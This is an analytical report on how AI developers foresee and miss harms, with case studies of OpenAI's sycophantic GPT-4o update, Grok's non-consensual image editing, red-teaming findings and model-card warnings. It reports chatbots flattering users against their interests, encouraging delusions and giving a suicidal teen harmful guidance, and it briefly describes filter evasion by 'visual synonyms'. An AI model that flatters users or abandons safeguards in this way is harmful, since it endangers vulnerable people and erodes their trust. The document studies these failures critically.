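Vaccaro and colleagues also object that red teamers usually stop once they get harmful content and rarely check what people could have done without the model. If a web search gives the same instructions for a dangerous chemical, the model may have added little. They propose dividing people's performance with the model by their performance without it, using harmless tasks in place of dangerous ones. If people complete 20% of a task with a search engine and 30% when they also have the model, the ratio is 1.5.

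Such a comparison would prevent some false alarms about dangerous information, but it matters less for many other harms. If a chatbot encourages a grieving user to hurt himself, the company should fix that behavior whether or not he could have found similar encouragement on a web forum.

Harms that build up over months are a more serious problem for red teaming. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that tests with fixed questions cannot capture what develops through sustained use. Most red teaming has the same weakness, since the longest time limit in the 2026 review was two weeks. Someone might talk to a chatbot every night for half a year and gradually stop seeing friends, without ever receiving an answer that a tester would mark as harmful. Defenders of red teaming have no good reply to this, so a company would also need other methods, such as following volunteers for several months.

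Defenders of red teaming acknowledge that it isn't sufficient. Ahmad and colleagues call it no panacea, and Bullwinkel and colleagues write that securing AI systems "will never be complete". Bullwinkel and colleagues compare it to computer security, where the practical goal is to make attacks cost more than they are worth. The defenders' main argument is that people can find harms that no standard test covers, because a standard test only measures harms that somebody has already described.

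Before OpenAI released an early version of DALL-E, red teamers found that they could get around its filters for sexual images with "visual synonyms", words for things that look like the forbidden subject. OpenAI strengthened the filters before the launch. In tests of GPT-4o's speech feature, red teamers found that the model sometimes answered in an imitation of the user's voice, even without an attack. OpenAI used the recordings to develop safeguards and tests that detect when the model departs from its assigned voice.

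The filters for sexual images are the clearer example of prevention, because Ahmad and colleagues say explicitly that OpenAI fixed them before the launch. The imitated voice better shows how testing can discover a problem. OpenAI could have listed sexual images as a risk in advance, and probably did, but a chatbot that imitates its user's voice is harder to anticipate. Testers can find this sort of fault by using a product normally, if they are free to report whatever seems odd.

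These examples come from the company that ran the tests, which naturally prefers to publish its successes. They show that red teaming can find unexpected harms, but not how often it does.

Even a thorough exercise tests only one version of a product. Ahmad and colleagues warn that companies often change their models after release, and that earlier findings may then understate the risks. If the bank's engineers retrain the model to write warmer, more persuasive notes, they will need to repeat the tests for threats and fraud.

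## How GPT-4o's flattery passed OpenAI's release checks

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. By the weekend people were posting examples of ChatGPT praising almost anything they typed. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) lists several, including its praise for a plan to sell literal "shit on a stick". When someone wrote that they had stopped taking medication and could hear radio signals through the walls, ChatGPT replied that it was proud of them for speaking their truth.

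Researchers use the term *sycophancy* for a model's tendency to flatter users and agree with them at the expense of the truth or their interests. OpenAI started withdrawing the sycophantic GPT-4o update on 28 April. Its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published four days later, explains how the update passed its checks. Companies seldom describe a release decision in this much detail.

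### The checks and which of them could stop a launch

GPT-4o had been in ChatGPT for almost a year, and OpenAI had updated it several times, mainly to change its personality and make it more helpful. For each update, engineers tested many small training changes separately, then combined them in one model. That model went through a *deployment review*, the tests and decisions that come before a release.

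| Check | What OpenAI looked at | Could it block a launch? |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Scores on fixed sets of questions about maths, coding, chat, personality and usefulness | Not formally |
| Expert spot checks, or "vibe checks" | How the model came across to experienced staff who talked with it | Not formally |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly help for malicious users, but also answers about suicide and health | Yes |
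| Tests for severe risks, and red teaming | Cyberattacks, bioweapons and other harms, for the most advanced models or risky new products | Apparently, since OpenAI lists them under safety evaluations |
| A/B tests | Ratings, preferences and usage among a small number of users | Not formally |

OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. It tested for made-up facts and deception, but mainly to track progress over time. Managers could hold a model back because testers disliked it, but no rule required them to.

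OpenAI's release checks were much better suited to catching requests for help with a crime than to catching flattery. OpenAI had made a similar mistake with GPT-3, when it prepared for propagandists but then saw a lot of more ordinary misuse.

### How the update became sycophantic

In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, software scores them with several *reward signals*, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. One signal might reward correct answers and another safe ones. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also changed the chatbot's memory and how recent its data was.

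Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The harm from infinite scroll also came from a combination.

A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 7 points and a flattering one 5, while users' ratings give the honest answer 5 and the flattering one 8. If users' ratings count for 20% of the total, the honest answer wins by 6.6 to 5.6. If they count for 50%, the flattering answer wins by 6.5 to 6. The two answers tie at 40%, so an engineer could raise the weight from 20% to 30% and still see the honest answer score higher.

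Lambert (2025) adds in *Sycophancy and the art of the model* that training a model on several rewards will increase whichever is easiest to raise. Flattering someone is usually easier than giving them a better answer.

### The decision to launch

For *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), The New York Times interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. The article reports that engineers made many versions of the update and A/B tested a handful that scored highly for intelligence and safety. A version that staff called HH did best because users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back every day.

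The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH seemed off, but accounts differ on how clearly it said so. OpenAI writes that some testers felt the behaviour was slightly off but worried more about tone and style, and that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in hands-on testing. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had created a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy.

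If the employees are right, testers had identified the fault before the launch, and OpenAI's account makes their warning sound vaguer than it was. Both accounts could be true if the Slack discussion never reached the people who wrote up the tests. The employees also spoke after the scandal, so they may remember the warning as clearer than it was. The Slack messages and their dates would show what testers had identified before the launch.

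OpenAI launched HH because users had liked it, and finished releasing it on Friday 25 April. Complaints began immediately. By Sunday staff could see something was wrong, and late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday they began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

Willison (2025), in a blog post also titled *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, thinks the biggest mistake was letting automated tests and A/B tests outweigh the spot checks. Lambert is more sympathetic. He estimates that OpenAI looks at hundreds of signals before a release, and nearly all of them were good. New models often seem odd in ways testers can't pin down, so a company that held back every odd model would release very few.

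That is a fair defence of not cancelling the update, but managers could have delayed it for a few days, with little downside, and asked the testers what exactly bothered them.

Some people in the industry suspected that OpenAI had made ChatGPT flattering on purpose and retreated only because of the reaction. Lambert disagrees, partly because the people who train models' behaviour at AI companies told him they don't think about keeping users hooked. However, Hill and Valentino-DeVries found that the rate at which people returned to ChatGPT had become an important measure by April 2025. Both can be true, because if managers choose between the engineers' versions partly by how often people come back, the company will still end up with a more flattering model even when the engineers never think about keeping users.

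### Why users' ratings could not reveal the fault

Ratings are good at exposing faults that annoy users, such as code that doesn't run, but they can't expose a fault that users enjoy, such as flattery. Each thumbs-up from a flattered user makes the flattery look like an improvement.

A larger A/B test would not have helped, because it would have measured users' preference for flattery more precisely without measuring whether flattery harmed them. Suppose 60% of users approve of an honest opinion of their business plan and 80% approve of a flattering one. A test with a thousand people will probably show that they prefer flattery, and a test with a million will show it with near certainty.

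The A/B test was also not independent of the training, because OpenAI had trained the model partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and then used the same kinds of ratings to evaluate it. The test therefore partly measured how well the training had raised those ratings, not whether raising them was a sensible aim.

Who rates an answer, and when, also matters. Lambert quotes John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders, who thinks sycophancy probably results when the person who wrote the request also judges the answer. A stranger has no pride invested in somebody else's business plan. Users also rate answers within seconds, but someone who quits their job because ChatGPT praised their plan may need months to find out that it was bad. One user reported that after an hour of conversation ChatGPT began insisting he was a messenger from God, and a user who believed that would probably not click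 thumbs-down.

The users who complained so quickly after the launch were not a random sample. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that OpenAI's "most vocal users" hated the update, and some of them were deliberately testing the chatbot, in effect acting as unpaid red teamers. One asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good idea and was told that it had potential. Most other users may have gone on enjoying the compliments.

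OpenAI could have tested for sycophancy without relying on ratings. Its *Model Spec*, the public guidelines for how its models should behave, says "don't be sycophantic" and states that the facts in an answer should not depend on how the user phrases the question. Testers could check this by asking each of a set of factual questions twice, claiming a different opinion each time, and counting how often the model's answer changes to match.

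Anthropic, a competitor, had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022, and Georgetown Law links to two public sets of test questions. A factual test of this kind might miss praise for a bad business plan, since there is no single correct answer. To catch such praise, testers could submit plans with obvious flaws and have someone else judge whether the model mentioned them.

### What people at OpenAI already knew

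AI researchers already knew about sycophancy. One had described the risk of "sycophant models" in 2021, and a 2023 study by Anthropic found that models trained to predict human preferences often favoured well-written sycophantic answers over accurate ones. OpenAI says its staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o "for a while".

OpenAI also knew about *emotional reliance*, in which someone becomes attached to a chatbot at the expense of other people, their obligations or their wellbeing. In 2020 an app called Replika was using its technology to provide artificial friends, and many users fell in love with them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that when Replika began charging for erotic messages, distraught users wrote online that they needed their companions to manage depression and suicidal feelings.

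Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, tested how its model answered questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. Staff argued about the risks in memos and on Slack, and some thought adults should be free to do as they liked. OpenAI and Replika eventually stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI banned developers from using its tools for "adult content", which addressed erotic chat but not dependence.

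Krueger told the reporters that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen", and the tests and memos from 2020 support her claim.

Testers noticed attachment again in 2024, when OpenAI gave them early access to a humanlike voice for GPT-4o. They thanked the chatbot more often than usual, and some told it "I'll miss you" when the testing ended. GPT-4o's system card, a safety report OpenAI published that August, discussed emotional reliance as a risk.

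OpenAI wrote in May 2025 that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice far more than they had a year earlier. That may be true of ChatGPT, but OpenAI's staff had seen people use Replika this way five years before. The company had researchers working on emotional reliance, but said their work had not become part of the deployment process. It had no check for sycophancy or emotional reliance that could block a release.

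### Studying attachment and distress

The humanlike voice led OpenAI to study how ChatGPT affects users' mental and social well-being. In late 2024 its safety researchers and a team at MIT analysed survey answers from more than 4,000 ChatGPT users, and had 981 other people use ChatGPT daily for a month. They were surprised to find that voice made no difference. On average, the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst outcomes.

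Heavy use may not have caused those outcomes, since lonely people may talk to a chatbot more, but it was at least a warning sign. In April 2025 OpenAI launched HH partly because its A/B test showed that people came back more often, a measure close to the heavy use that its own study had linked to those outcomes.

In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), OpenAI estimated what share of weekly users showed signs of distress. The numbers in the last column are those shares multiplied by the about 800 million weekly users ChatGPT had at the time.

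| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible heightened attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The groups overlap, and OpenAI warns that small changes in how it measures such rare conversations could change the estimates a lot. The first two rows count people in distress, whether or not ChatGPT harmed them. Among 800 million people, many would be suicidal or psychotic even if chatbots did not exist.

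The New York Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. The count includes only cases the reporters found, so it is not an estimate of the total.

### The lawsuits and OpenAI's defence

Adam Raine, a teenager in California, signed up for ChatGPT in 2024 for help with schoolwork. In March 2025 he began talking to it about suicide. It sometimes suggested a crisis line, but it also discouraged him from telling his family and eventually gave him practical instructions. He died in April, and his parents sued OpenAI in August. In their complaint, described in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, they argue that OpenAI could stop conversations about self-harm just as it blocks requests for copyrighted material, but chose not to.

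HH was in use for only a few days, so it cannot explain conversations that went on for weeks. The lawsuits are mostly about GPT-4o in general. Fortune (2025) reported seven more in November 2025, on behalf of six adults and a teenager, four of whom had died by suicide. The suits allege that OpenAI first released GPT-4o despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic. If court documents confirm this, someone at OpenAI specifically warned about the model's sycophancy roughly a year before the April update.

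A California court has since combined many of the suits for pretrial proceedings as *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). In April 2026, a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a separate suit over ChatGPT's alleged role in two deaths, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).

States have also sued OpenAI. Florida did so in June 2026 and eight more states on 14 October, as Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. The eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims about safety. They also cite its models' sycophancy and imitation of emotion as evidence that the company tried to make users dependent. Four private suits followed the same day, one over the death of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon. At the start of December, the families were still waiting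 to learn whether OpenAI could be held legally responsible, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*.

OpenAI says the Raines' complaint quotes selected parts of Adam's chats that need more context, and that the court should also consider his mental health and circumstances. This is a reasonable argument about causation, but outsiders can't judge from the complaint alone whether it is right.

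OpenAI's argument about foresight is weaker. IBTimes UK's *Adam Raine* quotes a court filing in which OpenAI blames the harm on "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use". Lawyers often list every defence that might apply, so "unforeseeable" may not be the company's considered view. But OpenAI's own safety evaluations included questions about suicide, so it clearly expected suicidal people to use ChatGPT. It may not have foreseen that its safeguards would work less well in long conversations, a weakness it acknowledged after the Raines sued.

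OpenAI has a better case when the question is whether it could foresee one particular person's actions. In a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, it argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. But a company that can't predict a particular crime can still predict that some users will talk about violence. Judge Chhabria drew a similar distinction between general and specific foreseeability in the AirTag case.

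### Whether OpenAI made the promised changes

In May 2025 OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a launch, even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its deployment review, give more weight to spot checks, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and publish the known limitations of each update.

Three months later, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the default. Its *GPT-5 System Card* reports significant advances in reducing sycophancy, and its *Helping people when they need it most* says that poor responses in mental health emergencies were more than 25% less common with GPT-5 than with GPT-4o.

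But GPT-5 launched without a standard test for emotional reliance. OpenAI later created one, along with a mental health test for conversations that show signs of delusion, psychosis or mania, and ran both on the August version of GPT-5. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that this version avoided forbidden answers in 51% of the emotional reliance cases and 27% of the mental health cases. An October update raised these to 98% and 93%.

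OpenAI built these tests around cases that its models were handling badly, so the figures don't mean that the August model gave bad answers to most distressed users. They do show how many failures a developer can miss when it doesn't test for them. OpenAI then added emotional reliance to the standard safety tests for future models, which is the clearest reform so far.

Outside testers agreed in 2025 that GPT-5 was safer. Psychiatrists at Stanford University and the charity Common Sense Media found it better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though it could not pick up harmful patterns over a long conversation. The MIT team also found an improvement, but GPT-5 still responded poorly to people who felt addicted to chatbots.

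In 2026 OpenAI worked on these weaknesses. *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) describes new tests that simulate long conversations. An August system card from OpenAI includes mental health tests in which simulated users try to provoke bad answers and, for the first time, separate tests for users under 18. These tests cover distress better than they cover everyday flattery, and the outside tests from 2025 concern models that OpenAI has since replaced, so neither set shows how sycophantic its late-2026 models are.

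Georgetown Law complained in July 2025 that outsiders could not check whether OpenAI had kept its promises. They still largely can't check its promise to block launches. The best evidence that OpenAI is keeping that promise would be a model that users rated highly but the company held back because testers disliked its behaviour. OpenAI doesn't appear to have described such a case.

OpenAI still has a commercial reason to please users. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with people and linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

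### Whether a quick rollback is good enough

OpenAI noticed the problem within three days and had removed HH by the fifth day. This arguably shows the system working, since no review catches everything and the company says real-world use helps it find subtle problems. The launch was also the kind of easily corrected decision that Collingridge recommended, since OpenAI could replace the model for everyone in about a day.

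This argument works well for obvious faults. HH flattered people so crudely that they joked about it. But after a few days OpenAI returned hundreds of millions of people to GG, a version from March that was also sycophantic, although less so. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had written that the "last couple of" updates were too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI kept GG because it didn't want to lose the gains in maths, science and coding.

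Complaints are even less likely to reveal harm that builds slowly, because a user who is becoming isolated may see the chatbot as the one thing going well. In March 2025, Altman and other leaders received strange emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. But OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and weren't yet searching conversations for signs of distress.

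Users' attachment to a model also makes it harder to roll back. When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, some users said the new model felt colder and that they had lost a friend. By mid-October Altman was ready to accommodate them, and users could choose a "friendly" personality. The Collingridge dilemma applies here too, because by the time a company learns that people depend on a product too much, many of them will object to losing it.

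A longer A/B test could detect some slow harms before a full release. OpenAI already gives different versions to different users, and since late 2025 it has been able to estimate how often users show signs of psychosis or suicidal intent. It could compare these groups over several months. If 0.07% of users normally show signs of psychosis or mania, OpenAI would need about 34,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a version that doubled the rate. Detecting a 10% increase would take more than 2 million in each group, which is still a small share of ChatGPT's users. The main drawback is the delay, because OpenAI would have to withhold a promising update from most customers for months while its competitors released theirs.

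### The four questions for each harm

Sycophancy passes the first two questions because people had imagined it and the Model Spec described it specifically enough to test. It fails the third because managers gave users' ratings more weight than the testers' doubts. The failure on the fourth question came earlier and mattered more. OpenAI had written a guideline against sycophancy but had not built a test to enforce it. With a test, managers could have compared two numbers instead of deciding whether a tester's hunch should overrule the data.

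Emotional reliance is a less clear case. Staff had imagined it by 2020. They suspected that a humanlike voice would encourage it, but their own study linked it to heavy use, and there is no sign that anyone predicted how safeguards would weaken over a long conversation. OpenAI also gave the risk too little weight, and admits that personal advice was not a primary focus. Running a study was a sensible response to uncertainty, but OpenAI did not make emotional reliance a standard safety test until October 2025, 14 months after the system card discussed the risk and two months after GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default.

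## Grok's image editing and non-consensual sexual images

The warnings about Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, were much clearer than those about OpenAI's flattering update to GPT-4o, whose testers struggled to say what was wrong with it before launch. Critics had written that people would use Grok's image tools to undress others in pictures without their consent, and some users were already doing so in public. xAI then gave the tools to everyone on X (formerly Twitter), the social network it owned.

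### From separate apps to public replies

From late December 2025, anyone with an X account could reply to a photo someone else had posted, tag Grok and ask for a change. Grok then edited the photo and posted the result in the same thread, whether or not the person in it had consented.

"Undressing" apps had existed for years, mostly on niche websites and the messaging app Telegram. People usually had to pay or make some effort to use them, according to Reuters' *Elon Musk's Grok AI floods X with sexualized photos* (2026). X removed that obstacle and published the results. Someone who makes such a picture in a separate app still has to decide to share it and find an audience. On X, the victim's friends and colleagues could see the picture under her post, and strangers could see that the request had worked and copy the request. When a musician in Rio de Janeiro protested on X about what users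 had done to her photo, more users did the same.

### Warnings before the launch

On 6 May 2025, the news site 404 Media reported that people were getting Grok to undress women in its public replies (Maiberg, 2025, *Grok AI allegedly misused to 'Remove Clothes' from women's photos on X*). A week earlier, the US House of Representatives had passed a bill to criminalise publishing sexually explicit images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones (Newcombe, *Elon Musk's Grok AI Is as Gross as You Might Expect*).

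At that point only dozens of users seemed to be involved. After the report, Grok began refusing such requests, according to Digital Camera World's *Remove her clothes*. The block must have had gaps or lapsed, because in June a post on X about the same problem got more than 27 million views.

In August xAI released Grok Imagine, an image and video generator with a "spicy" setting that allowed nudity. Ten days later, 15 organisations asked US authorities to investigate. In their letter, the Consumer Federation of America's *Urgent request for investigation into xAI's "Grok Imagine"* (2025), the groups pointed out that 38 states already had laws against AI-generated intimate images made without consent, and that xAI did not offer the spicy setting for real photos that users uploaded. They wrote that removing this limit would be "a small moderation choice" and "would unleash a torrent of obviously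 nonconsensual deepfakes".

The letter is unusually good evidence of foresight because it is dated and names the decision that would cause the harm. The prediction wasn't exact, since the groups were writing about videos from a separate generator and the images that flooded public replies were stills. But anyone who read the letter and the reports from May had a nearly complete description of what happened.

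### What staff knew

*Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, draws on interviews with more than half a dozen former employees of X and xAI. It reports that safety teams at X repeatedly warned managers that the AI tools could let users make illegal sexual images of children or celebrities. One person who worked with Grok's image generator estimated that it had complied with about 90% of the requests they saw to undress someone. Reuters found a lower rate in January, when Grok fully or partly met at least 28 of 102 public requests made in ten minutes.

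Staff also knew of a gap in X's defences. Platforms usually find child sexual abuse images by comparing uploads with a database of known ones, and a newly generated image has no match there.

For most of 2025, xAI's AI safety team had two or three people. X's safety staff struggled to work out whom to contact at xAI. In early December, three senior employees responsible for safety announced that they were leaving.

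The Post doesn't date most of the warnings, and they may have been weaker than former employees remember. But X's official reports also suggest that it paid little attention to the risk. The EU's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to assess the risks of their services every year. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) says that none of X's three reports mentioned Grok, and that one classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Neither company seems to have published any pre-launch review of the editing feature.

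### How many images

Use of the feature rose sharply on 31 December, after Musk shared joke pictures that Grok had made. Over nine days Grok's account posted more than 4.4 million images, 14 times as many as in the nine days before. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) gives two estimates of how many were sexualised, one by The New York Times and one by the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit that studies online abuse.

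| | The New York Times | CCDH |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 31 December to 8 January | 29 December to 8 January |
| Images checked | 525,000 | Random sample of 20,000 |
| Method | Two AI models, with people checking a selection | AI-assisted classification |
| What counted | Sexualised images of women | Sexualised images of anyone |
| Share | At least 41% | 65% |
| Estimated total | 1.8 million | 3 million |

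In CCDH's sample, 101 images appeared to show children. Scaling that count up to the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok posted in those 11 days gives an estimate of about 23,000. Sampling error hardly affects the 65%, but 101 is a small count, so sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000. Vergnolle writes that users generated "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, which presents the estimate as a minimum and treats CCDH's category as if it were the legal one.

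A larger uncertainty is what counts as sexualised. CCDH counted images of anyone in swimwear or underwear and did not assess whether people had consented, according to Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok's Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days*. Some users were editing pictures of themselves. The Guardian reported that a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, who looked at consent more directly in a much smaller sample, found that nearly three-quarters of the posts were requests for non-consensual images of real women or minors. Even if only a tenth of CCDH's 3 million images were made without consent, that would be 300,000 in 11 days. Neither estimate includes images people made privately in Grok's app or on its website.

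### The restrictions and the tests of them

X first responded at the start of January, when its Safety account warned that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face consequences, as Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) reports. When Reuters asked xAI about images of children, it replied, "Legacy Media Lies".

On 8 January X limited image generation by Grok's account to paying subscribers. The number of images fell sharply, but critics accused the company of charging for abuse, and the separate Grok app remained free, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026). On 14 January X announced that nobody could use Grok's public account to put real people in revealing clothing any more. It also promised to block such edits elsewhere on X and in Grok, but only in places where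 they were illegal.

Nine Reuters reporters then tested Grok with photos of themselves and each other, telling it that the people shown had not consented. Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* reports that Grok produced sexualised images in 45 of 55 attempts in mid-January and in 29 of 43 attempts two weeks later. The drop from 82% to 67% could be chance. By then Grok's public account had stopped producing such images in large numbers. So the restrictions mostly ended automatic publication, which had made the abuse much worse, but people could still make the images privately and post them themselves.

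Months later, reporters were still finding sexualised deepfakes of famous women on Grok. Henry Ajder, who studies deepfakes, says Grok's safeguards were still below the standard of other mainstream tools (IBTimes UK, *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*).

### What other companies were already doing

The reporters also gave the same or nearly the same requests to OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama, which declined them all. These companies may have tightened their rules after seeing what happened to X, but the August 2025 letter quotes a Verge journalist who wrote that Google's and OpenAI's video generators already had safeguards against sexual content and celebrity deepfakes.

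A few reporters' requests can't rule out that some people get around the rivals' safeguards. The 35 US state attorneys general who wrote to xAI in January accepted that other AI platforms had similar problems, according to Kelley Drye's *35 State AGs Don't Grok xAI, Issue Letter of Concern*. They still thought Grok deserved special attention, partly because xAI had built its models to produce explicit content.

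xAI's own record is better evidence that safeguards were feasible. Grok had refused such requests in May, and Grok Imagine had kept its spicy setting away from uploaded photos in August. In January X largely stopped the public images within about two weeks, once it chose to.

### The argument that users are responsible

Musk said that Grok refuses to produce anything illegal, that "adversarial hacking" of its prompts sometimes has unexpected results, and that xAI fixes such bugs immediately. He also said he knew of no naked images of minors made by Grok. In July 2026 xAI sued a man who had used Grok to make sexualised images of adults and children, as Moon (2026) reports in *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes*.

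The users who asked for the images are responsible for them. Some worked to defeat the safeguards, and *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) cites a 404 Media report on a Telegram channel where people did this repeatedly. But that can't explain Reuters' results, because the reporters openly told Grok that there was no consent. xAI also played a larger part in the abuse than Apple did with AirTag, because Grok made the images and posted them from its own account, while a stalker hides the tracker himself.

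A company can obey local law, as Musk promised to do, and still let its users do a great deal of harm. In some places, the law covers nudity and explicit sex acts but not other sexualised images that people make to humiliate someone. Reuters deliberately asked only for images that fell short of nudity.

### Regulators and courts

Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines banned Grok in January 2026. On 12 January Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, began investigating X and could fine the company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue. The case was still open in mid-October, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), but Ofcom had narrowed it to X's duties on illegal content and had not issued provisional findings. According to Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns*, Ofcom can't investigate the standalone Grok service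 for generating illegal images because the UK's Online Safety Act doesn't cover that.

The EU's investigation began two weeks after Ofcom's. According to the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), it covers whether X sent the Commission a risk assessment of Grok's features before deploying them, as the law requires for changes with a critical impact on risk. That case was also unresolved at the start of December, when an EU ban on AI tools for undressing people took effect. Vergnolle doubts that Europe needs new rules as much as enforcement of its existing ones.

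In the United States, California's attorney general opened an investigation in January, and a group of teenagers in Tennessee sued xAI in March. In another case, women are suing over sexual deepfakes of themselves. A federal judge in California refused to pause their case or move it to Texas, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*.

Minnesota banned undressing apps and websites from 1 August, with fines of $500,000, according to TechSpot's *Elon Musk's xAI fails to block Minnesota law banning AI-generated nudify apps* (2026). Elon Musk's xAI, now called SpaceXAI, asked a federal court to block the law, and the US Justice Department supported the request. The judge refused it on 4 September, according to Raw Story's *Elon Musk suffers setback in crusade to take on law* (2026).

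### What could have changed the decision

People had imagined this harm and described it specifically enough to act on, so it would count as "reasonably foreseeable misuse" on almost any reading of the phrase. It is harder to say whether managers gave it the right weight. X's "low risk" rating suggests that they underestimated it, but they may instead have understood the risk and accepted it for growth. Siddiqui and colleagues report that Musk was pushing staff to increase the time people spent with Grok. Daily downloads of the app rose by 72% in January, but that was after the launch, so it can't show why xAI went ahead. xAI plainly failed on the fourth question, because it had a working block in May and launched the feature in December without one.

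Another forecast would therefore have added very little. A premortem gets quiet employees to speak up, but X's safety teams were already doing so. Constructive technology assessment brings in outside critics, but 15 groups had already written to the authorities.

Red teaming could at least have produced numbers, which are harder to dismiss than a general worry. Testers could have used photos of consenting volunteers and reported, for example, that Grok sexualised 80 out of 100 and that X's filters caught 3 of those images. xAI could also have turned the requests that Grok began refusing in May into an automatic test for every later version, as OpenAI did with attacks on DALL-E 3.

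But a failed test prevents harm only if it stops the launch, and that depends on whoever has the power to overrule it. One former xAI employee said that Musk regarded safety measures as censorship, according to The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*. If that is right, he would probably have launched the feature even if it had failed an internal test.

Pressure from outside seems to have worked better. Grok began refusing requests after the press report in May 2025, and X's January restrictions came amid investigations and threats from several governments. Public anger was also growing, so it is unclear whether government pressure or public anger mattered more. The US authorities who received the August letter had four months before the launch, but there is no sign that any of them opened a public investigation in that time. A state attorney general could have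 asked xAI to explain in writing how it would protect people in real photos, and to give notice before it loosened the limit. Even if xAI had refused, its managers would have known before the launch that a regulator was watching.

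## Developers' warnings compared with recorded AI incidents

Grok's image editor, AirTag and the other products above are well known because they went wrong, so they can't show how often developers foresee harm. Two studies come closer by comparing large collections of developers' written warnings with databases of reported AI incidents. In both, developers wrote mostly about faults in the AI system itself, and much less about how people might use it or how it might affect society.

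### Warnings in model cards

Developers who share an AI model often publish a *model card*, a short document that describes what the model is for and where it fails. In *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) collected the cards on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, as they stood in July 2024. Of 461,181 cards, 64,116 had a section on risks, but in 52,983 cases the developer had left the template's request for risks unanswered. Only 2,672 cards had a risk section that was not a copy of another, and 9,668, about 2% of the total, contained an actual warning.

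The share of model cards with a risk section fell from 17% to 14% in the two years to 2024. Rao and colleagues suspect that many newer models are adaptations of older ones, and that developers reuse the old text.

Using a language model, they sorted the warnings under seven headings. They did the same for 869 cases in the AI Incident Database, and compared both with 967 risks that researchers had described in published work. Bias and toxic content made up 44% of developers' warnings but 27% of incidents. Technical failures and limitations made up 37% of warnings and 24% of incidents. The other five headings were less common in the warnings:

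| Kind of harm | Developers' warnings | Researchers' lists | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | Under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

Rao and colleagues call malicious use a blind spot, especially for developers. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation alone accounted for 15% of incidents. The researchers think both groups neglect such harms because these harms depend on unpredictable human behaviour.

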